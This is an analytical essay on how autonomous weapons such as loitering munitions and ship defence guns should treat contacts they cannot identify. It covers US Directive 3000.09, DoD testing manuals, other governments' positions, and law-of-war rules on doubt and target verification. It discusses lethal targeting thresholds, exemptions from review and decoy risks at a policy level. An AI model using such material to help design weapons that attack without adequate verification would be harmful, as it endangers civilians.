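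The exception for missile defences is less satisfying. An operator who can only stop the gun has a few seconds to overrule it, and automation bias is likely to be strongest in that situation. The scale gives the operator a veto but does not specify what the gun should do about an object that neither the software nor the operator can identify in time.

Commanders have sometimes chosen more human control without a treaty requiring it. The original Brimstone missile found its own targets after launch, which did not fit Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided version, so that a person could select the target.

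## What military policies require, from DoD Directive 3000.09 to its counterparts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets standing US rules for autonomous weapons from design to use, whereas the Royal Air Force changed Brimstone to fit the rules of one campaign. The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

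That gives little guidance to designers of a munition that will encounter an unfamiliar truck after its radio link fails. Another clause in the directive comes closer to setting a default.

### End the engagement or ask

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

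If the munition is pursuing a radar vehicle that drives out of the search area, the clause plainly applies, and the munition must end the pursuit or request operator input. The unfamiliar truck is different because it is inside the area and twenty minutes remain.

On a narrow reading, the clause does not apply to the truck, because the limits concern when, where and in what conditions the weapon operates, and the munition could complete an attack on the truck without breaking any of them. On a broad reading, the clause does apply, because a commander who sends the munition after three types of radar has set an operational constraint, and attacking something that may be none of the three does not match the commander's intention.

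The broad reading better fits the directive's purpose of reducing unintended engagements. But software cannot check a commander's unstated limit. If designers want the clause to cover unrecognized objects, they have to specify the limit, for example as a minimum quality of match with the library. The munition must then stop or seek operator input when a match falls below that minimum.

The clause also assumes there is an engagement, but the directive's glossary does not define "engagement." If the software has not selected the truck as a target, there is arguably no engagement to end, and the munition may keep circling or following it. A ship's gun that never opens fire on an unfamiliar missile also complies with the clause.

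| Situation | Does the clause apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle leaves the search area | Yes | End the attack or ask |
| The same, with the link jammed | Yes | End the attack |
| Unfamiliar truck, limits cover only time and area | Probably not | Designers' default decides |
| Unfamiliar truck, limits include a minimum match | Yes, once an engagement has begun | End the attack or ask |
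| Weather radar that the software confidently labels a target | Yes, on the broad reading | Software notices nothing and attacks |
| Gun holds fire at an unfamiliar missile | No | Designers' default decides |

Under US policy, a weapon that has begun an attack, reached one of its limits and lost contact with its operator must stop the attack. This works for a munition with enough fuel to reach an empty field, but a missile in its last second of flight has no good way to comply.

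### What "minimizing failure" means

The Department of Defense defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended. It lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes. A truck that a munition does not recognize can therefore cause a failure even if every part of the munition works. A defensive gun that lets a missile through has also failed.

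The duty to minimize failures is narrower than this definition. A weapon has to achieve its mission while keeping unintended engagements acceptably rare and limited in effect. An unintended engagement involves a use of force, so a gun that does not fire has not caused one. If the missile then hits, the deaths count only indirectly, because protecting those people was part of the mission.

For a default *d*, let $U(d)$ be the harm from unintended engagements and $M(d)$ the share of the mission that the weapon achieves. The directive then asks for

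$$U(d) \le u \quad\text{and}\quad M(d) \ge m$$

where *u* is the acceptable level of harm and *m* is what the mission requires. A weapon that never fires meets the first condition perfectly and fails the second, which is why the definition rules it out. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes the wording to mean that the department does not expect zero failures.

This does not rule out holding fire on unrecognized objects. Suppose a group of munitions must destroy at least 70 of 100 enemy radars, and commanders accept at most 5 wrongful attacks. The software recognizes 80 of the radars but fails to recognize the other 20, as well as 40 harmless vehicles. For simplicity, assume that it makes no other mistakes and every attack succeeds. The lower half of the table shows what happens if the enemy disguises another 20 radars.

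| Unfamiliar radars | Default for unfamiliar vehicles | Radars destroyed | Wrongful attacks | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hold fire | 80 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 | Fire | 100 | 40 | No |
| 40 | Hold fire | 60 | 0 | No |
| 40 | Fire | 100 | 40 | No |

After the disguise, neither default meets both of the directive's conditions. The directive requires both and does not rank them, so somebody has to lower the objective, accept more wrongful attacks, improve the software, or keep the munitions out of that mission.

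The directive contains no figures for *u* or *m*. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Fuze designers have long worked to a limit of one safety failure in a million, but the directive sets no such limit for a weapon's choice of target.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

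The reviewers verify that the weapon will end an engagement or ask its operator for input when it cannot stay within its limits. Since 2023 they have also had to verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls this an important addition. Reviewers could use it to ask what the weapon does when it meets an unfamiliar truck, although the directive does not list that question. A legal review is a separate requirement.

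Before fielding, the officials also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment and data, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming helps munitions handle a new type of vehicle, but only after one of them has encountered it and sent back data.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. A munition approved for temperate Europe might need one before it is used in the tropics. Much depends on who decides whether a change is substantial. For example, a programme office might regard retraining a classifier as routine maintenance, even though retraining can weaken the classifier's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

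Users also put weapons to uses they were not designed for. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. People were still guiding that bomb. If a unit repurposes an autonomous munition in the same way, the software has to handle scenes nobody tested it on.

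Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles, aircraft or bases against attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

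The two groups of defensive weapons may engage only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. All four groups must still meet the directive's testing requirements and its general policy, including the clause on ending an engagement or asking for operator input.

The default is hardest to choose for weapons in the second group, because holding fire can get the people they defend killed. The exemption makes sense because navies have decades of experience with such guns and sometimes need them quickly. But it also means no senior official has to examine what the gun will do about an aircraft it cannot identify.

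The exemption for uncrewed vessels, new in 2023, is harder to defend. If a gun on an uncrewed boat holds fire, the navy may lose a boat. Arkin's argument that a machine can take risks to avoid killing someone is strongest in this situation. Scharre points out that the exemption for crewed ships has a condition about urgent or large attacks, which this one lacks. A crewed aircraft also counts as equipment, so the boat's gun could skip the senior review even if its default behavior endangers an unidentified pilot to save an empty boat. Ordinary approval procedures or the rules of engagement might still prevent that.

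In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The general policy still applies, so the weapon must end an engagement or ask an operator for input when it reaches its limits, but senior officials no longer have to verify that it does. The testing guidebook describes the kind of situation that could lead to a waiver, in which commanders want a system for an imminent operation and fielding it now could save lives, but testers have not covered some of the expected conditions and the system has already behaved in unintended ways. The guidebook presents this as an open ethical problem.

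### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. The table compares the provisions that matter most for defaults.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits at which a weapon must stop or ask | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work this way | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
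| Minimizing failures | No explanation of the term | Acceptable risk while meeting mission objectives |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate item in the review | Reviewers must check them |
| Exempt supervised defences | For crewed bases and platforms | Also for uncrewed vehicles, and by networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Lost link on uncrewed platforms | No engaging of targets that an operator has not selected | No equivalent sentence |
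| Waiver | Three officials request it, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials can request it, with no stated exception |

The changes make the directive stricter in some ways and looser in others. The newer version puts more limits on where a weapon may operate, and Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But he also calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". The change to the waiver probably matters less than it seems, because another part of the 2023 directive requires legal reviews.

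The Department of Defense came closest to a written default for a weapon operating on its own in its lost-link rule, which covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or degraded, such a weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. For example, a drone could continue towards the tank its pilot had chosen, but it could not select and engage a different one.

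The sentence appeared in a list of conditions for skipping the senior review, and a weapon that did not meet them needed approval from the three officials. So a programme could apparently still seek approval for a drone that began choosing its own targets when jammed.

The 2023 directive gives no reason for dropping the sentence. Judging from the two texts, the most likely reason is that the drafters thought it redundant. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs the review anyway. Scharre set out to comment only on the most significant changes and did not mention this one, which fits with it being a minor edit.

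The department may also have wanted more freedom to build weapons that keep fighting under jamming, which armies clearly want. But this is a weaker explanation, because both versions allow such weapons with senior approval. The drafters may also have dropped the sentence by accident when they reorganized the list of exemptions and replaced the old terms for manned and unmanned platforms.

Even if the sentence was redundant for weapons that work as intended, it gave designers a rule about what the others must not do when a link fails. The present exemption depends on what a weapon is *intended* to do. In the earlier example of a target that drives behind a barn, the drone might lock onto the nearest similar vehicle only because of how an engineer wrote the matching routine. Nobody intended an autonomous mode, so senior reviewers may never see the drone. The general duty to minimize failures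 still covers this problem, but less specifically than the old sentence did.

### Testing with unfamiliar data

The department's rules for operational testing address unfamiliar inputs more directly. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, who use it to measure what the finished model can do. The developers never see the fourth, which is an independent test set.

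The independent test set must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs and include out-of-distribution samples. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the software just to pass the test, as in the earlier example of a system validated only in temperate Europe.

These samples are meant to demonstrate "robustness to diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". Testers can measure this for a known radar under snow, because it has a correct label and they can count how often the software gives it. If a truck with a dish on a mast belongs to none of the model's classes, the right response is to give no label, so testers have to score refusals as well as correct labels. A programme could satisfy the wording by including plenty of radars under snow, without testing how the software responds to unknown trucks.

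The requirement also has no minimum number of new samples, and the number matters a great deal. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p* after a perfect score, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With 50 samples and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 samples without an error. The samples must also resemble what the weapon will meet in use, which is hardest to arrange for equipment that an enemy has kept hidden.

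Beyond the classifier, the manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do outside its expected performance envelope and notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. Testers must also support monitoring of fielded systems, including automatic alerts and the ability to revert to "safer modes" if performance becomes a problem. The manual leaves designers to work out what a safer mode is for a particular weapon. For the munition, it might be circling without permission to attack, but a ship's gun may not have a safer mode.

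The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most target classifiers do. It excludes generative AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature. Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing of a drone that learned its manoeuvres by reinforcement, but the manual gives testers no detailed procedure for it. This gap matters in practice. Just Security mentions a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's generative model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

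The testing guidebook of September 2025 gives advice for earlier stages of development. It notes that nobody can know in advance every scenario an autonomous system will face, and gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without touching anything else. A list of objects to avoid will never include everything that might enter the workspace, but a requirement to touch nothing at all would prevent the arm from picking up the tool. Similarly, a target library cannot include everything a weapon might encounter, and a rule never to fire would prevent the weapon from doing its job.

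The Department of Defense estimates that combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces could easily number in the billions or trillions. At a million simulations a day, testing a billion combinations would take less than three years, and testing a trillion would take more than 2,700. The guidebook therefore recommends using automated searches to find the conditions in which a system's behaviour changes abruptly, then running real tests in those conditions.

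Its advice on *failure path testing* comes closest to explaining how to test a default. Testers feed the system invalid or unexpected inputs, cut its network connection or exhaust its memory. Then they check whether it recovers, uses a fallback or at least fails "in a predictable and safe manner". A good test for the munition would put an unfamiliar truck under it, jam the link and run down the fuel at the same time, because a default that works for each problem separately may fail when they coincide.

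The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor can overrule complicated software. It describes a wrapper with the authority to guide the system to "a fail-safe condition", with responses ranging from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown. Much of the discussion concerns protecting people and vehicles during tests, where range staff can clear the ground and arrange a safe place to stop. The guidebook acknowledges that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. In combat, that boundary also depends on what the enemy does.

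### The directive in 2026

The 2023 directive may soon change. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Donald Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. A White House memorandum, probably the same order, told the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. According to Just Security, that period was still running on 24 July, so it ended by 22 October at the latest. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, which could change any of the clauses above.

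Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the existing review process into statute and require systems to include methods for intervention or termination and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". Here "fail-safe" means handing control back to a person. That is a sensible fallback for a munition with a working link, but it does little for one whose link is jammed or for a gun that has 13 seconds to open fire.

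The draft bill would also require records of each system's target selection data and logic, and a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would cover some of the cases that accident investigations miss, since they seldom examine incidents in which nobody died. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational test office, which wrote Manual 5000.101, the job of checking that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies. However, the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

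The Pentagon is reorganizing how it buys and uses drones. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. In September, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The plan depends on legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

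This could change who is responsible for a weapon's default response to an unfamiliar object, though it does not by itself change what that response must be. The directive makes the heads of the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons, while other combatant commands mainly have to use them as approved. The new command is to have powers like those of a service, possibly including its own acquisition authority. If it develops weapons, the directive will presumably need to give it the same duty to design and test them safely.

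*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo intended to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons are already exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. For those weapons, the ordinary approval process is one of the few remaining occasions for someone to ask how the weapon treats a contact it cannot identify, and speeding up that process could leave less time for the question.

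### Other governments

The US has also promoted similar principles abroad through the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. According to the Department of Defense's summary, states should test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

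The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which require AI to be "governable". NATO adopted a principle of the same name in 2021, with nearly the same language about disengaging or deactivating systems. In all three texts, the main remedy is to switch the system off. That helps only if switching off is safe, which it is not for a ship's gun when the ship is under attack. The remedy also applies only to unintended behaviour. If designers build a munition to attack anything that roughly resembles a radar, an attack on a weather radar may be a terrible result of behaviour they intended.

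Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It also said that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns its broader ethical principles into duties for the people who develop and manage AI systems. Setting limits in advance resembles the American clause and has the same weakness, because it helps with the unfamiliar truck only if someone has made recognition one of the limits.

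China proposed a different approach in a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. It appears to require all five features. If so, a munition with an off switch would fall outside this category, however it treated objects it failed to recognize. Weapons outside the category could be acceptable if people kept enough control over them, but the paper did not specify how to engineer them.

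Russia and Israel have argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and a new treaty unnecessary. When 152 states voted in December 2023 for a General Assembly resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, Russia voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. These diplomatic positions are very weak evidence of how weapons software behaves. The design of Israel's Harpy suggests that by default it ignores emitters that do not match its target radars. Reports about Russia's V2U do not establish what it does when its classifier has low confidence.

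Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a weapon chose its own target. A 2021 United Nations report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Just Security notes that some analysts interpreted this as the use of a fully autonomous weapon. The manufacturer disputes this, saying that a person is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

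## What the law of war requires in case of doubt

Military policy leaves much of a weapon's default behavior to its designers, but the law of war has a rule for doubtful targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states, contains this *rule of doubt*. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects normally used for civilian purposes. If a munition's failure to recognize a truck always counted as doubt in this sense, the law would already require the munition to hold fire by default.

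### The attacker's duties

An attacker may target enemy combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and *military objectives*. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Every other object is civilian. An air-defence radar qualifies as a military objective by its nature, while a hotel qualifies by its use as long as troops are sleeping there.

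Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, anyone whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts note in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of Articles of War blog posts on the US military's legal manual, that the drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered". Several delegations had wanted wording that an ordinary soldier could understand.

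Article 52(3), on objects, is narrower because it covers only those "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as churches, houses and schools. An attacker who is in doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan an attack or decide to launch it to do everything feasible to check that its target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The international lawyer Aurel Sari recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the negotiators rejected a stricter draft, which would have required attackers to *ensure* that they had identified targets correctly. An attacker who checks carefully and still hits a television crew's van has therefore not necessarily broken this rule.

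Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive. This rule applies if a munition's camera picks up a television channel's logo on a truck it is about to strike. If the munition can't identify the truck, neither condition is apparent yet, so the outcome depends on the rules about doubt and verification.

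If the link to a weapon is jammed, its operator will not learn that it has met a logo it does not recognize, and only the software can stop the attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls for weapons that let a user monitor the situation and deactivate them in time. Weapons without this ability should be able to destroy or neutralize themselves, with self-deactivation as a back-up. The ICRC adds that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. An attacker may have to use a slower weapon if it would let a person intervene and spare civilians.

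### Which states the rules bind

Additional Protocol I binds 174 states by one count, but not the United States. States that have not joined it are bound only by *customary law*, the rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC considers the duties to verify targets and to cancel mistaken attacks part of customary law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule of doubt is customary law. Nasu and Watts call its status unsettled and note that even the ICRC's study of customary law supports the presumption only in its commentary, not in its rules. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, writing in the same Articles of War series, argues that the rule is customary as it applies to persons, and cites a 2004 judgment of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

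Schmitt has stronger evidence against any American claim to be exempt from the rule on objects. The amended protocol on mines, which the United States joined in 1999, has the same wording as Article 52(3). When the US government sent that protocol to the Senate in 1997, it described the obligation as already customary for all weapons. A mine that explodes when someone steps on it is a very simple autonomous weapon, so the United States has accepted this presumption by treaty for at least one kind of autonomous weapon.

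Even so, the Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual* stated that "no presumption of civilian status exists", out of concern that a presumption would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The department reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The announcement, included in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, describes the manual as authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel.

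The revision still lets commanders attack despite some doubt, if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. In its press release, the Department of Defense stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

One contributor to Articles of War welcomed the change as correcting a legal mistake. Another, a practitioner, objected that targeting almost always involves doubt and that the manual does not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also found that the revision created confusion about how to implement it. Software engineers would have the same complaint, since they need a numerical threshold for certainty.

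The 2023 text was apparently still in force in August 2026, when Sari cited it as the current edition. But Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians. These people helped commanders apply the text, and a presumption that depends on good-faith judgement is weaker if fewer people can question that judgement.

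### How much doubt is too much

No attacker is ever completely certain, so a rule that forbade attacks at the slightest doubt would forbid nearly all of them. Sari collects the standards that different states and institutions use:

| Who set the standard | When an attacker may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC's commentary on the protocol | Not while there is even slight doubt; the attacker must seek more information |
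| United Kingdom | Unless there is "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | If the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | With "reasonable certainty" |
| United States | With an honest belief that rests on more than speculation |

Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a probability, one above one half. Nasu and Watts point out that under the Norwegian manual, doubt is also weighed against the consequences of not attacking, so even this threshold can vary.

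Schmitt thinks an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target would be very valuable and less when an error would kill many civilians, so he considers it a mistake to look for a fixed threshold of certainty. The US manual similarly lists several relevant factors, including the time available, the risk to civilians, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Courts and expert groups have generally asked what a reasonable attacker would have done in the same circumstances.

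This sliding scale closely resembles the firing threshold that comes from weighing expected harm, and it fits how commanders decide. Its weakness is that the person who estimates the target's value is usually the person who wants to attack it. The problem is worse with a munition, because someone has to set its threshold before launch without knowing who will be standing near the truck.

### Can a classifier's score express doubt?

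Suppose designers program a munition to attack only when its classifier scores the label "radar" at 90 per cent or higher. Sari argues that software which withholds fire below a set level of confidence complies with the rule of doubt, because it does not treat the object as a military objective. The rule prescribes what must happen in case of doubt and does not specify who or what must apply it. Whether 90 per cent is high enough is then a question about the quality of the system.

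The ICRC disagrees, at least about people. It argues that whether someone is a civilian depends on context, conduct and intent, which nobody can reduce to numerical values in a target profile. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whatever the motive, but the thief remains protected if the aim is to sell the weapons for personal gain and loses protection if it is to help the enemy.

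Sari's argument works in principle, but only if the score measures whether attacking the vehicle would be lawful. A classifier's score for "radar" does not measure that, since the vehicle might be a radar whose crew has surrendered. A classifier can also give a score above the 90 per cent threshold to an object that any sensible person would have doubts about.

A score that is well calibrated in testing can be too high in the field if targets are rarer there. Suppose half of the test images showed radars, and nine in ten of the images that scored 90 per cent really were radars. A score of 90 per cent then multiplies the odds of a radar by nine. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a radar, that score raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8 per cent. The munition would attack, although the vehicle is far more likely to be harmless and the attack would fail Norway's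 standard.

A threshold can therefore help apply the rule of doubt, but the system also needs a novelty detector and a realistic estimate of how common targets are in the area.

### When does verification end?

People normally verify a target before they fire at it. A person activates an autonomous weapon before it selects a target, so lawyers disagree about when the duty to verify must be fulfilled.

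The ICRC treats an attack as starting when a person activates the weapon. It holds that people must make the legal judgements, and because they no longer take part in selecting targets after activation, they have to make those judgements beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out in its area while it is active. This is realistic only under tight restrictions, so the ICRC wants a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, in situations where no civilians are present.

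Sari answers that nobody can finish verifying a target that does not exist yet. He divides verification into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the target
2. judging how reliable that information is
3. deciding whether the target is legally a military objective
4. confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that was checked

The duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will strike. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the shape the sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. So the duty is not met until the weapon has identified its specific target.

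With the Harpy, people complete the third task before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and loading their signatures. The munition does most of the rest by detecting a signal and comparing it with those signatures. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on Israel's SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognizes targets from learned images. Such a weapon would rely on visual features that are only correlated with lawful targets, so more of the verification would depend on its software. A dish on a mast, for example, could also belong to a television van.

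Sari presents the ICRC's position as a dilemma. If only people may make these judgements, and they can't complete them before the target exists, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim. But people can sometimes verify targets in advance. If a navy knows that every ship in a closed stretch of sea is an enemy warship, it has in effect verified whichever ship the weapon selects. This verification fails only when something unexpected turns up, as the truck does.

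Under both views, a munition without good evidence must not attack the truck. The views differ on who could have broken the law, and when. In Sari's view, the munition's default is part of how the attacker verifies targets, so a default of attacking unfamiliar trucks violates, during the flight, the duty to verify. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates the munition without knowing whether such trucks could trigger a strike has already launched an indiscriminate attack, whatever the munition then does.

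Sari's reading is closer to the text of Article 57, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked". It also fits national practice. Norway's manual, for instance, requires an attacker who loses sight of a targeted person to identify that person again. A drone whose target disappears behind a barn has the same problem. The ICRC's reading is the safer guide for commanders, because it requires them to consider unfamiliar objects while they can still call off the launch. But even Sari argues that, all else being equal, the duty requires human involvement where people could feasibly verify a target better than the machine.

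An unfamiliar object also matters when it isn't the target. Suppose the munition correctly recognizes a radar, but a van it can't identify is parked beside it. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody can judge that without knowing what is near the radar. Sari sees three options. The weapon could send the picture to a person, which is slow and needs a working link. Its software could judge whether the harm would be excessive, which is beyond current technology. Or it could be programmed to break off whenever civilians may be at risk, which makes it less useful but is the only option that a munition whose link is jammed could follow today.

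### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law mostly regulates attacks, not weapons. He is responding to the common argument that autonomous weapons are unlawful because machines can't tell civilians from combatants. An ordinary bomb can't do this either, yet it is lawful if the person who drops it aims at a military objective and takes the required precautions. For most attacks on equipment in a war between regular armies, distinguishing a lawful target largely means recognizing a tank or a jet.

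Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker would have to choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

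One objection is that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone aims at them. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and does not aim at anything in the legal sense; the commander directs the attack, and its target is the command centre.

That is a good answer for the command centre, because everyone the drone might shoot is inside a lawful target, but it doesn't apply to a munition that searches a road. The road is not a military objective, so a commander can't describe a strike on a television van there as incidental to another attack. The van is the object of the attack, and the attacker had a duty to verify that it was a lawful target.

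Wood adds that lawyers judge attackers on what they could reasonably know, so a pilot far above a trench does not have to notice a wounded soldier whom an infantryman could see. If applied carelessly, this standard would give armies a reason to buy munitions with poor cameras. The duties to do everything feasible to verify targets and to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm both discourage this.

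### An unknown vehicle

How these rules apply to a contact that a weapon can't match to anything in its library depends on what other evidence there is:

| Contact | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | None | Hold fire |
| Vehicle | It is transmitting signals that guide missiles | Attack may be lawful |
| Person | None | Hold fire |
| Person | The person is shooting at troops | Attack may be lawful |
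| Fast inbound object | There is time to check further | Check before firing |
| Fast inbound object | It is on an attack course and there is no time | Firing may be lawful |

The presumption that an object is civilian in case of doubt may not cover an unknown truck. Nasu and Watts read Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I as leaving out means of transport, because armies and civilians both use them. The presumption in the revised US manual has no such gap, since it applies to objects in general. On this reading, the US manual gives an unknown truck more protection on paper than the protocol does, although the United States never joined the protocol.

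The gap matters little in practice. The attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that the truck is a military objective, and failing to match it to anything in the library is not evidence that it is one. The truck probably also has a driver, and Article 50(1) covers people wherever they are, so doubt about who is in the cab counts against attacking even if doubt about the vehicle does not.

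The law requires evidence that an object is a military objective, but it does not require anyone to identify the model, so a failed match does not necessarily mean there is legal doubt. If an unrecognized truck is sending signals that only a missile-guidance radar would send, a reasonable commander could conclude that it is a new enemy radar. A munition that holds fire at every unfamiliar shape is therefore more cautious than the law requires. Designers could allow for this case by having the munition accept signals as a second kind of evidence, though a decoy transmitter could then draw an attack onto an ordinary truck.

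The ICRC describes the opposite danger, in which civilians match a weapon's target profile. If soldiers are driving converted utility trucks and the profile includes that shape, families fleeing in similar trucks will match it too. The software would register no doubt, so a default for doubtful cases would not protect them.

### An unknown person

The law is clearest about people. If a weapon can't establish that someone is a combatant or is taking a direct part in the fighting, it must treat that person as a civilian. Even Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts this for wars in which fighters wear no uniform, where attackers often have to withhold fire until a person does something hostile. He suggests that a conservative program would treat people whose role is unclear as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise.

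The rule leaves out one important kind of doubt. Software may correctly recognize an enemy soldier by the uniform but be unable to interpret a gesture the soldier makes. Article 50(1) doesn't apply because the soldier is not a civilian, but Article 41 protects soldiers who should be recognized as having surrendered or as being too badly hurt to defend themselves. Wood stresses that the soldier has to express the intention to surrender clearly, and thinks machines can recognize standard signs such as raised hands.

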